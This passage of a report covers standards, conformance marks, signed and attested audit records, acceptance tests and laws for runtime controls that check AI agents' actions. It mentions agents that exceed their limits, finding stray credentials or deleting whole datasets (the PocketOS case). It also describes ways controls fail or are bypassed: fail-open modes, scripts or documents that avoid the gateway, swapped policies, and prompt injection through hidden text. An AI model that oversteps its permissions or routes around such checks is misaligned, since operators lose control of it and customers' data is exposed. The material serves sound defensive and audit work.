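| First published | 2 June 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Version | 0.3.1-beta, in preview | 0.1.0 |
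| Main subject | A policy file and the program that evaluates it | Messages between an agent and a Guardian |
| Pauses | 8 | 16, of which 6 are mandatory |
| Rule language | Rego, Cedar or the customer's own engine | Left to the Guardian's maker |
| Verdicts | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer |
| Session history | Host includes it in every snapshot | Running record with a chain of hashes |
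| If the control fails | Deny | Mandatory check that the Guardian is alive; the list of core requirements has no separate fail-closed rule |
| Inventory of components | Tools listed in the policy file | Optional, for seven kinds of component |
| Who leads it | Microsoft | OWASP, after coordination by Zenity |

The OWASP standard has a clear counterpart for six of Microsoft's eight pauses, all except the ones before and after each call to the model. Microsoft's list has no separate pauses for memory or sub-agents, though a host could treat a memory operation as a tool call.

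The more important difference is what each makes portable. With Microsoft's specification, the retailer can take its rules to another agent framework but has to keep using Microsoft's runtime or write a compatible one. With OWASP's standard, it can connect one Guardian to several platforms. If it switches to another company's Guardian, it may have to translate all 30 rules, because the new product may use a different language.

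The two could work together if somebody built a Guardian that receives OWASP's messages and uses Microsoft's runtime to reach its verdicts. Most of the verdicts translate directly. Microsoft's "transform" corresponds to OWASP's "modify", and "escalate" to "ask". "Warn" would have to become "allow" with a note in the log. OWASP's "defer" has no exact equivalent, although Microsoft's approval step can suspend an action until the host gets an answer.

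There is little sign of a merger. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* reported that in April, before either document appeared, Microsoft was talking to OWASP's agent security community about the toolkit's future. According to Rubinlake, the planned move to a foundation had not happened by September. Microsoft's June announcement does not mention the other standard, which had launched six days earlier, and OWASP's September announcement does not mention Microsoft's standard.

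### MCP, Agent2Agent and the Agentic AI Foundation

The protocols that agents already share might seem a more natural place for verdicts. The Model Context Protocol standardises how an agent finds and calls tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how agents from different makers exchange information and tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts both protocols, according to its *Projects*. It also hosts formats for instructing coding agents, a sandbox and gateway software.

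Neither MCP nor A2A includes a standard verdict. The Agent Control Standard's roadmap plans to add "deny" and "modify" to both protocols in the project's third major version. Until then, the standard wraps an MCP message in one of its own, and the outer message carries the Guardian's answer. A gateway can still refuse an MCP call, but MCP gives it no common way to signal that the agent should wait for approval or that the gateway has altered the email.

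Agentgateway, one of the foundation's projects, does apply access rules to individual tools (Hayes, 2026, *Three Standards Bodies Are Writing the Rules for Agent Infrastructure*). But it is one particular piece of software, and other gateways may not be able to interpret its rules.

The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 has mixed consequences for controls. Under the previous version, a server could give each connection a session number, which the agent's software had to include in every later request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the new version removes sessions, so every request stands alone. This lets a company spread requests across many servers. Each request also names the tool in its header, where a gateway can easily read it.

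But a gateway that enforces the retailer's rule has to recognise that the agent sending an email is the one that read a customer record five minutes ago. It can no longer rely on MCP's session number to do so. The retailer would need to add its own identifier, and the agent's software would have to include it in every request. A gateway that couldn't link requests to a session would have the same problem as Microsoft's runtime with an incomplete snapshot.

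The new version also makes it easier to add optional features to MCP as extensions with their own version numbers. An extension could define verdicts without changing the core protocol, but it would be useful only if the software at both ends supported it. A verdict inside MCP would still not cover a script that contacts the mail service directly.

### Whether a shared interface is enough

The count of 30 rules and 4 adapters is right only if a rule means the same thing on every platform. For example, the rule about email recipients checks the "to" field, but one platform may put hidden recipients in a separate field, and another may call the field "recipients". A third may let the agent share a document with the courier without using an email tool. The standard input gives the rule a fixed place to look for a tool's inputs, but it does not determine what those inputs are called or what they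 do.

Somebody therefore has to describe the tools in common terms. If each of the retailer's four platforms has ten tools that the rules must recognise, staff must write 40 descriptions and revise them whenever a supplier changes a tool. This is still less work than writing 120 versions of the rules, but the simple count leaves it out.

The OWASP inventory provides part of a common vocabulary. It labels each tool with an abstract capability, such as deleting files, running programs or sending data over the network. A rule against deleting files could then apply to any tool with that capability, whatever its name. These categories are too broad for the retailer, because messages to the warehouse and to the courier both count as sending data over the network.

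Labels on data are harder to share, because each firm decides what its own labels mean. Microsoft's manifest accepts any label the customer chooses. The retailer may use "internal" for anything its employees can read, while a supplier uses the same word for material that contractors can also read. If the supplier's agent passes a document to the retailer's agent, the same label then means something different. A shared format can transmit the label, but the two firms have to agree on who counts as an insider, probably in a contract.

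There may also be too many standards for any one of them to let a policy work across platforms. Gen has published the AI Agent Runtime Safety Standard. BIAN, an association of banks and their technology suppliers, offers the *Agent Governance Protocol*, which was at version 0.9. Microsoft has contributed a format for limits and approvals on tools to a third project, Oracle's Agent Spec. If two of the retailer's platforms used one rule format and two used another, it would need 60 versions of its rules as well as the adapters. That is half the original number, but twice the 30 it would need with a single format.

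Companies that sell controls wrote much of this material, and the designs tend to suit them. The OWASP standard gives a central role to a separate Guardian, the kind of product Zenity and Pillar sell. Microsoft's specification puts Microsoft's runtime at the centre of every decision. Rubinlake adds that one maintainer dominates work on the toolkit, so outsiders may have little say in how it changes.

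This is not a reason to reject either document. Security vendors have experience with the practical problems, and the MIT licence lets anyone copy the work and develop their own version if its owners neglect it. OWASP's ownership gives some further protection against control by Zenity, although security companies such as F5 and WitnessAI sponsor the OWASP project. Microsoft has also collected endorsements from CrewAI, IBM and KPMG, but endorsements take little effort, and only CrewAI's comes from the maker of a framework for which Microsoft describes an adapter.

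Fogel hopes the Agent Control Standard will do for controls what OpenTelemetry did for monitoring data, where a common format let firms collect records from many vendors' software. That precedent is encouraging for adoption, but monitoring data is still useful when a platform leaves out an event, whereas leaving out a pause lets the retailer's email reach the courier unchecked. The agents' makers would have to provide every pause the retailer's rules need. The adapters for Claude Code and Cursor, however, came from the standard's own project and use the hooks that Anthropic and Cursor already offered.

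## How can an outsider check that a control is in place and works?

Suppose the retailer buys a control that works with one of these interfaces. Its auditor, or a large customer, may want to know whether the control keeps customer data inside the firm. The auditor can ask whether the product meets a published specification, whether it was running with the right rules when the agent acted, and whether it stops what it should. Each question needs its own check, because a product can pass every review but be switched off on the day of a leak, or run all year with an ineffective rule.

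### AARM's nine requirements

Errico's AARM paper, which described the four places to put a control, also sets nine requirements for products that claim to follow it, with a test for each. A product that meets the first six qualifies as AARM Core, and one that meets all nine qualifies as AARM Extended.

| | What the control does | Status | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Holds every action and blocks those the policy denies | Mandatory | Forbid an action, attempt it, and confirm that nothing happened and a record exists |
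| R2 | Keeps the session's history and the sensitivity of the data read | Mandatory | Run several actions and check what history the policy engine receives each time |
| R3 | Judges actions by fixed rules and by the user's request | Mandatory | Write a rule for each of AARM's four classes of action and check the results |
| R4 | Supports all five verdicts | Mandatory | Trigger each verdict and check its effect |
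| R5 | Signs a record of every action | Mandatory | Check the fields and signatures for several verdicts |
| R6 | Ties each action to a person, account, agent and session | Mandatory | Act as different users and check the records |
| R7 | Measures drift from the user's request | Optional | Run a session that gradually strays and check that the control reacts |
| R8 | Sends records to the firm's monitoring tools | Optional | Check that they arrive in the right format |
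| R9 | Gives each action only the permissions it needs | Optional | Request a read, then try to write with the same credential |

Under R2, a control that has no way to classify data must treat it as highly sensitive. The retailer's order notes, where employees sometimes type addresses, would then count as sensitive until somebody classified them, and the control would wrongly block more actions. R4 requires a control to limit how many actions can be waiting for more information in one session, and to deny further actions beyond that limit.

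Errico prohibits any fail-open mode, but the test for R1 only attempts a forbidden action while the control is working. An assessor who followed the test exactly could pass a product that allows every action when its policy engine crashes. The paper is also inconsistent, because elsewhere it allows a control inside an agent's code to fail open and only recommends blocking.

R3 is loose in a different way, because it requires a control to consider the user's request, but the paper's only method for measuring drift from that request is in R7, which is optional. Two Core products could therefore treat the same request quite differently. A product that applied only a few fixed prohibitions would fail R3, however well it enforced them.

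The shorter version 1.0 on AARM's website has the same nine headings as Errico's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (2026) but requires less information in each record. The paper requires each record to identify the person for whom the agent acted and to include the action's outcome. The website version requires only the action, the verdict, the time, the policy context and a link to the agent's identity. A product could meet the website version without recording which employee gave the agent its task, so a buyer should ask which text the reviewers used.

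### Who awards the AARM mark

The February paper describes Errico as an independent researcher, but Errico (2026) writes in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* that AARM came out of product research at Vanta, which sells compliance software. Vanta gave the specification to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Cloud Security Alliance had launched a month earlier. The alliance announced the donation on 29 April in *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). Errico still leads the technical work as a co-chair of the alliance's AARM working group.

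"Aligned", one of two AARM labels that are easy to confuse, means that a company has declared itself to be working on the same problem. AARM's *Builder Registry* listed more than 50 such companies in June and required no testing. One company listed under "Aligned" describes its product as a control plane for "AARM-conformant policy enforcement". Another product is a recorder by the company's own description, since it captures MCP traffic and keeps an audit log.

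A vendor must pass a review to be called "Conformant". It must have customers using the product, hold a recognised security certificate such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and take part in the AARM community. (Vanta's software helps firms obtain such certificates, so Vanta has a small commercial interest in that condition.) An AI agent then interviews the vendor for about an hour and requires a screenshot or document for every "yes". The working group reviews each submission before approving it. According to AARM's *Conformance Requirements*, the report can take up to 14 days.

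This is more demanding than a questionnaire, but the vendor still runs the tests and chooses the evidence. A screenshot of a blocked email is weak evidence that the product would block the next one. The working group is also open to companies that sell controls, so reviewers may be judging competitors or colleagues. Cloud Security Alliance's *Technical Working Group* promises that conformance decisions will be made in the open, which should let others check them. In April, Errico said that a mark with the weight of an audit by the alliance still had to be built.

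Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal had qualified as AARM-conformant by the end of April. AARM's *The system category for agentic runtime security* described five conformant products in June. Airia (2026) announced on 3 August that it had also qualified, and put the worldwide total at fewer than ten. Airia says the mark certifies that its gateway intercepts "every agent-initiated action", but the gateway can only intercept actions that reach it.

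### Whether AARM can keep the market open

Errico's stated aim was to preserve interoperability and buyers' choice by publishing common requirements before the market settled on proprietary products. The requirements do help buyers choose, because the retailer can write "AARM Core" into a tender and have every bidder answer the same six points. This is useful in a market where a notification can count as enforcement.

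They help much less with interoperability. AARM prescribes no rule language or message format, so the retailer might have to rewrite its rules if it switched from one conformant product to another. An auditor might also need different software to read each vendor's records.

Microsoft Defender was already inspecting tool calls three months before AARM appeared, and Amazon released its AgentCore policies a few weeks after it. Copilot Studio's interface has only two verdicts, so it could not meet R4 as it stands. AARM therefore seems more likely to become a checklist for buyers than a way to make products interchangeable.

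Its supporters differ in how strongly they endorse it. Resilient Cyber, whose founder is another co-chair of the working group, calls it the strongest candidate for a common standard and praises its requirements as ones assessors can measure. Cloud Security Alliance's *AARM* (2026) calls it a work in progress and warns against overstating its maturity. Version 2.0, which is meant to cover several agents working together, is still only planned.

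### Signed records

A conformance review happens once, perhaps months before the events an auditor is examining. To find out what the control did on a particular day, the auditor needs records from that day that nobody could have altered since.

Errico's paper requires a signed record, or receipt, for every action, including those the control allows. The receipt contains:

- the tool, operation, parameters and time
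- the session and its history up to that point
- the person, service account and agent involved, with their permissions
- the verdict, the rule that produced it and the reason
- any approval or delay, and how it ended
- the outcome, including errors

The control signs the receipt with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature on an ordinary computer, without contacting the retailer or the vendor. If somebody has changed "deny" to "allow" in the receipt, the check fails. Before signing, the control must put the receipt into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, because the same content in a different order would produce a different signature.

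Separate signatures do not reveal a missing receipt. A hash chain, like the one in OWASP's Agent Control Standard, does. With three receipts r₁, r₂ and r₃ and a hash function H, its codes are

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂, h₁), h₃ = H(r₃, h₂).

If someone deletes or edits r₂, the auditor can no longer reproduce h₃. AARM requires signatures but only recommends a chain, and recommends it for the session history. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is an August proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It builds a chain into its log format but leaves signatures optional. An auditor should want both, since anyone who can edit an unsigned log can also recompute all its codes.

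Someone can still delete the last few receipts from a signed chain, and the chain will end earlier. Whoever holds the private key can also rebuild the whole chain with a different history. The retailer can guard against both by regularly sending the latest code to an outside party, who can later check that the chain still matches it.

The auditor can find actions that never reached the control by comparing the receipts with another system's log. If the mail server sent 1,000 emails from the agent's account and the receipts show 997 allowed, three emails bypassed the control. Full receipts include the text of each email, which contains the addresses that the retailer's rule protects. The retailer therefore has to secure the receipt log as carefully as the customer table.

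### What hardware attestation adds

A valid signature shows which key signed a receipt, but not what software was using the key. The documentation for *cMCP*, a control for MCP tool calls, notes that an "allow" decision from ordinary software does not prove that the policy engine was intact or that it ran the policy on disk. A dishonest administrator could load a weaker policy for an hour and still get properly signed receipts.

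Hardware attestation uses the processor to establish what software was running. The control runs in a protected virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software, known as a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A verifier compares the measurement with the value expected for the approved software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, cMCP also includes the policy's hash in the attestation before any tool call runs, so the verifier can detect a substituted policy.

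TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a common format for this kind of evidence. The June developer preview, version 0.1, includes a sample record for a payments agent. The record identifies the agent, the model and the processor type, and gives the measurement, the policy's hash, the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript. It labels the data "confidential" and lists the enforcement mode as "enforce". The mode field could help an auditor catch a control that was only logging.

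TRACE takes most of its parts from existing standards:

| Standard | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| RATS | The roles of the machine that produces evidence, the verifier and the party that relies on the result |
| EAT | The format of the record |
| EAR | The format of the verifier's result |
| SLSA | Evidence of how the software was built |
| SPIFFE | The agent's identity |
| SCITT | An entry in a log to which people can add but from which they cannot delete |
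| MCP and A2A | The tool calls in the transcript |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | An inventory of the model's components |

OPAQUE, which sells protected computing environments, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over the specification and would provide neutral governance. The Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work, according to *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026). The project's code library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but the number of users is probably far smaller because automated systems often download such libraries repeatedly.

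Most of these backers would profit from wider use of attestation. In Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*, an Intel vice-president argues that firms need cryptographic proof that their policies were enforced. Intel makes processors that supply this proof, though the argument may still be right. The preview works only on certain Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware and on OPAQUE's own platform, so a retailer with ordinary servers would have to move its control to one of these before it could produce a record.

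Attestation also requires trust in some parties. The Agentic AI Foundation mentions a device costing under $1,000 that fits between a computer's processor and its memory, and concedes that this kind of evidence reduces the number of parties that must be trusted but doesn't eliminate them. This matters most when the firm under audit runs the control in its own building, because it then has physical access to the machine. The sample record includes a hash of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a firm that uses Claude over the internet can't measure those weights itself and would have to rely on Anthropic for the hash.

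### One blocked email

AARM and TRACE are separate specifications, but a control could use its AARM receipts as the transcript for a TRACE record. Suppose the retailer's control does this and an employee asks the agent to arrange a collection.

1. The agent looks up the customer. The control allows the call, notes that the session now contains personal data, and signs a receipt.
2. The agent tries to email "14 Mill Lane" to the courier. The control blocks the email. The receipt contains the recipient and text, the earlier lookup, the employee's identity, the verdict "deny" and the rule against sending customer data outside the firm.
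3. The agent sends a second email that only asks about collection times. The control allows it and signs a third receipt.
4. The control computes a hash of the three receipts. The TRACE record for the session includes this hash, a count of three calls, the policy's hash, the mode "enforce" and the processor's measurement.

Months later, the auditor receives the receipts, the TRACE record and a copy of the policy that the retailer says it approved. The auditor checks each receipt's signature, then hashes the receipts and compares the result with the hash in the TRACE record. The two won't match if a receipt has been deleted. The auditor also compares the policy's hash with the one in the record, which would expose a weaker version loaded for the afternoon, and checks that the measurement belongs to the approved software.

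If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that the approved control, running the approved policy, blocked this email. But the agent could have shared the address in a document that never passed through the control, so Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, went too far when he told Poireault that firms could use TRACE to prove what their agents "actually did".

### Why the rules need a separate test

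None of this evidence, including a hash that identifies the policy exactly, shows whether the policy is good. The telephone company's mistranslated rule could have produced a validly signed and attested receipt for every payment request it wrongly blocked.

An AARM mark has the same limit. Version 1.0 on the website requires conformant products to address eleven kinds of threat, including prompt injection and poisoned memory. But none of the nine tests in the paper includes a planted instruction, and the tester can choose any rule to test. For example, a product passes the test for R1 if it correctly blocks email to a made-up address. The review does not cover the retailer's own rules, labels and connections, which are added later.

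### What an acceptance test should contain

The retailer therefore needs to test its own installation before it relies on it. A useful test includes actions that the control must block, harmless ones that it must let through, and deliberate failures of the control. For the rule on customer data, it might look like this:

| What the tester does | Should the courier receive it? |
|---|---|
| Emails a customer's address after reading the record | No |
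| Sends the same email to the warehouse, with the courier as a hidden recipient | No |
| Describes the customer's house without giving the address | No |
| Shares a document that contains the address | No |
| Sends the address from a script | No |
| Reads the record in one session and emails the address in another | No |
| Asks about collection times after reading the record | Yes |
| Gives the courier the warehouse's own address | Yes |
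| Stops the policy engine, then emails a customer's address | No |
| Delays the engine's answer past the time limit, then does the same | No |
| Removes the "customer data" label, then does the same | No |

The harmless cases are essential, because a control that blocks everything would pass all the others. The retailer should decide beforehand how many wrong blocks it will accept. It should also check a test inbox at the courier's end to see whether the message arrived, since a "deny" log entry shows only what the control recorded.

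If the model refuses to write a forbidden email, the control never receives a request, so the tester doesn't learn whether the control works. The tester should therefore first submit forbidden calls directly, without the model, and then run whole sessions with the real agent to check that the control receives the history it needs.

A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time on the same facts, so for such a rule the tester gains more from varied cases than from repetition. A control that relies on a model's judgement needs many more trials. If it misses none of *n* forbidden emails, the highest miss rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

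(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which makes *p* roughly 3/*n*. After 30 emails without a miss, the true rate could still be almost 10%. It takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%, and even then only if the test emails resemble the ones the agent will really send.

The payment rule that accepted a forged account record had looked sound until researchers attacked the rule itself, so at least one tester should read the policy and try to get round it, as an attacker would. The retailer should keep some test cases secret from the vendor, who could otherwise write rules to fit them. It should also repeat the test whenever the agent, its tools or the control changes.

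### Certification of agents

An outside certifier could run such a test and publish the result, so that each customer need not repeat all of it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists "agent certification" among the CSAI Foundation's programmes, but its April announcement does not describe what an agent must do to pass. The announcement also introduced an annex on catastrophic risk for STAR for AI, the alliance's assurance programme for AI systems. The annex covers loss of human oversight and uncontrolled behaviour, and concentrates on what assessors can test in live systems. The alliance is introducing it in four phases between June 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early for results.

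AARM calls for vendors to hold certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages security in general. A company can hold one and still sell a control that lets actions through when it fails. When a vendor offers any certificate as evidence, the buyer can ask whether the certifier attempted forbidden actions, whose rules were in force, which version it tested, and what happened when the policy engine stopped.

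## What do governments and the law require?

Certification is voluntary, and in most cases so is the use of runtime controls. As of early December 2026, neither the European Union's AI Act nor Colorado's AI law requires a company to check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. The US government's main guidance on agents is also voluntary.

Some older laws require a check before particular kinds of action, whether a person or a machine takes them. The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires a broker's systems to reject orders above preset limits on credit, price or size before they reach an exchange. An AI agent that trades through a broker is subject to the same checks as a human trader. No equivalent rule covers the retailer's agent when it emails a courier.

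### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that publishes technical guidance but does not regulate companies. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agents. The launch notice, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, sets out three strands:

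- helping industry to develop standards for agents, and keeping the US in a leading position in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols for agents
- research on the security and identity of agents

The first strand will produce "voluntary guidelines", according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The third strand includes security evaluations partly meant to help consumers compare products. These could help a buyer of controls, since vendors run their own tests for a mark such as AARM's.

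NIST had already begun collecting evidence through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which it published on 8 January and kept open for comments until 9 March. The request covers agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software. NIST sorts defences into changes to the model, restrictions on the surrounding system, and human oversight, and asks how mature each is. Runtime controls fall under the last two categories, which include limits on tools and "approvals for consequential actions". NIST also asks how far companies can undo what an agent has done, as Railway now can for 48 hours after a deletion.

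A concept paper followed on 5 February. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed building working examples from commercial products and publishing a practice guide. The project would cover how to identify an agent, what to authorise it to do, how to link it to the person it works for, and how to log its actions. It would also track where prompts and data come from, so that policies can take their origin into account.

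One of the paper's questions resembles the retailer's problem. Even if an agent has permission to use each of several sources, somebody must decide how sensitive the combined result is and who may receive it. The standards Booth and colleagues are considering include Next Generation Access Control, which can update its policies in response to events. In principle, such a system could withdraw an agent's permission to email outsiders after the agent reads a customer record. The first phase would cover only agents inside a company, not those from untrusted outside sources.

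### What NIST has published since

On 18 May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the responses on agent security. NIST's blog post of 27 August, *Back to the Future*, draws on comments on the concept paper. It warns companies against giving agents a person's login, long-lived keys or broad access. It also describes agents that find stray credentials or delete whole datasets, both of which happened at PocketOS.

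The post warns that too many approval requests cause "consent fatigue", as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers also suggests. NIST adds that approvals given without thought do little to establish who is accountable. For more detailed authorisation, the post points to AuthZEN, a standard way for software to consult an outside policy engine. The post therefore endorses checks outside the model, but only as one option among many. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

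An executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An "SI agent" in a recent NIST document may therefore be an ordinary AI office assistant.

That project could come closest to a requirement, at least for the government itself. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies must draw on for their own systems, and an overlay adapts it to one type of system. NIST plans overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Its January plan, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), put the volume on agents last of five, with the series due to be final in 2027. In October, NIST still listed both agent overlays as "proposed". A draft report that NIST (2026) released on 9 November classifies attacks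 on agents and the defences against them, and is open for comment until 18 December.

### Practices for highly capable agents

The US document that most clearly describes a runtime control is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It advises companies to write a control policy with "infrastructure for automated enforcement", send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to block or shut down an agent quickly. It also advises them to test these defences before use and to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in them.

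All ten practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they "may also apply" to deployers.

The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The PocketOS deletion seems to fit this definition, but Errico's example of an agent obeying hidden text in a PDF does not, because NIST, NSA and CISA count an attacker's instructions as instructions. A runtime control has to stop both, but a firm that adopts this definition needs a separate procedure for prompt injection.

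### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks a retailer's job applicants and emails rejections would be high-risk, while one that answers the retailer's customers usually would not. The table applies the Act's main articles to the hiring agent. A "provider" is roughly the company that develops a system and supplies or uses it under its own name.

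| Article | What it requires | What a runtime control could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and test the system | Block prohibited actions, such as contacting an applicant's current employer |
| 12, logging | The system must record relevant events automatically | Record each request and verdict, though a tool that only logs could also meet this article |
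| 14, human oversight | People must be able to understand the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it | Hold each rejection until a recruiter approves it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must cope with errors and resist manipulation | Block an email prompted by hidden text in a CV |
| 26, duties of deployers | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Alert the people in charge and supply the logs |

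A provider could probably argue that a stop button and an easy way to reverse a rejection satisfy Article 14, even if nobody approves each email. That argument is weaker for actions that nobody can reverse. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so if the hiring agent could send an applicant's medical details to outsiders, the provider would have trouble explaining why it had left out a simple check on recipients. A regulator or court could therefore conclude that a particular agent needed a runtime control, even though the Act never mentions one.

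The Act does require a check before an action for one narrow and serious kind of decision. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it. The law allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. In a runtime control, this would be a "hold for approval" verdict with two approvers. The Act leaves the design of the software to the provider.

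### Dates and European standards

Many compliance guides still give 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules apply. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amending package on which EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, the date for systems such as the hiring agent moves to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, it moves to 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, a company that breaches them can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (The limit is lower for small firms.)

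The delay gives the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC more time to prepare standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. Once the European Commission has cited one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers. Providers may use another method, but they then have to show that it is good enough.

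The standards could settle questions that the articles leave open, such as which of an agent's steps a log must include. But they cover every kind of AI system, from medical scanners to exam-marking software, so they are unlikely to require a hook before every tool call.

### Colorado's two laws

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, before it applied. The law would have required companies that used AI in important decisions to run a risk management programme, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators had already postponed it from February to 30 June 2026. Its replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027.

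The new law covers automated technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It focuses on telling people about the technology, explaining decisions that go against them, and letting them correct wrong data or ask for a human review after the decision. If the retailer's agent wrongly rejected an applicant in Colorado, the law would help the applicant challenge the rejection, but it would not require the retailer to hold the email for review first.

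### Singapore and ISO

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It is voluntary, and addresses checks on actions more directly than the AI Act or Colorado's law. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, and to decide when a person must approve an action, such as a payment or a permanent deletion. It also advises them to check whether human oversight still works over time, because reviewers can come to trust a system too readily.

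The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes how an organisation should manage its AI, with policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. An auditor can certify a company against it. The company decides which controls its risks require, so a certificate does not establish that any particular agent has an enforcement point.

### Who answers for a missing or faulty control

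Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for how a high-risk system is designed, and the deployer for how it is used. The hiring agent's provider would be at fault if recruiters had no way to stop the agent, and the retailer would be at fault if it put someone without training or authority in charge of stopping it.

A deployer can become a provider without intending to. If the retailer uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, and the assistant's maker did not intend it for hiring, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. The retailer must then meet the design requirements itself. Firms that build their own agents on a platform such as Copilot Studio should check this early, because the vendor's standard controls may not have been designed for the new purpose.

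Most of the retailer's agents will not be high-risk, so older laws matter more for them. If the retailer operates in the EU, data protection law requires it to secure customers' data appropriately for the risk and to choose suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees. A customer whose address leaks can claim compensation from the retailer for any resulting harm, unless the retailer proves that it was in no way responsible. Using a bundled control does not transfer these duties to the vendor, but it may help show that the retailer took reasonable care, particularly if the retailer tested the control.

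Courts have been unsympathetic to deployers that blame the software. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a passenger about fares. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. Vendors can also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against the maker of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent (in the legal sense) of the employers who used it. The ruling did not decide who was liable.

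How the vendor and deployer finally split the loss depends largely on their contract and on who made the mistake. Suppose the retailer connects a policy service to Copilot Studio, the service answers too late, and the agent emails a customer's address to the courier. If the retailer had kept Copilot Studio's documented fail-open default, it would struggle to blame Microsoft. It would have a better case if it had chosen blocking and the email went out anyway. Even then, software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, and a vendor may promise very little for a preview feature.

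The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software will be able to claim against its manufacturer. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants will need to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, and the loss of data used for professional purposes does not count, so a company in PocketOS's position could not use the directive to recover the cost of a deleted business database.

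All of these disputes depend on evidence of who did what. When an employee lets an agent use their personal login, the mail server's log lists the employee as the sender of any email the agent sends. Partly for this reason, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it.

### Should the law require runtime checks?

People outside the company are often the ones harmed. The retailer's customers cannot inspect its agent or choose its settings, and compensation does not make a leaked address private again. Vendors' fail-open defaults and optional toolkits also do not adequately replace a rule. A legal minimum would stop a firm from saving money by leaving the control out.

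*Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's review of responses to NIST's request, found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks rather than create a new regime. It lists Amazon and Microsoft among those who took this view. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes". These companies would have to pay for compliance, which helps explain their opposition, but the technical record gives it some support.

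A law that named a technique could go out of date within months. A rule written in June 2026 might have relied on MCP's session IDs, which were removed from the protocol in July. A company could also comply with such a law by using a control that does not work. If a law had required PocketOS to put a gateway in front of its agent's MCP tools, the deletion command would still have bypassed the gateway. Requiring human approval for every action might be worse, because approval fatigue leads people to approve requests without checking them.

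Controls are also difficult to run well. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, says the hardest control the advisory recommends is continually verifying an agent's identity and authority at runtime. It says the policy has to work as a live system, with reliable context and answers fast enough not to disrupt the agent. Large companies can employ people to do that, but a small firm might meet a general mandate by buying the cheapest product with the right label.

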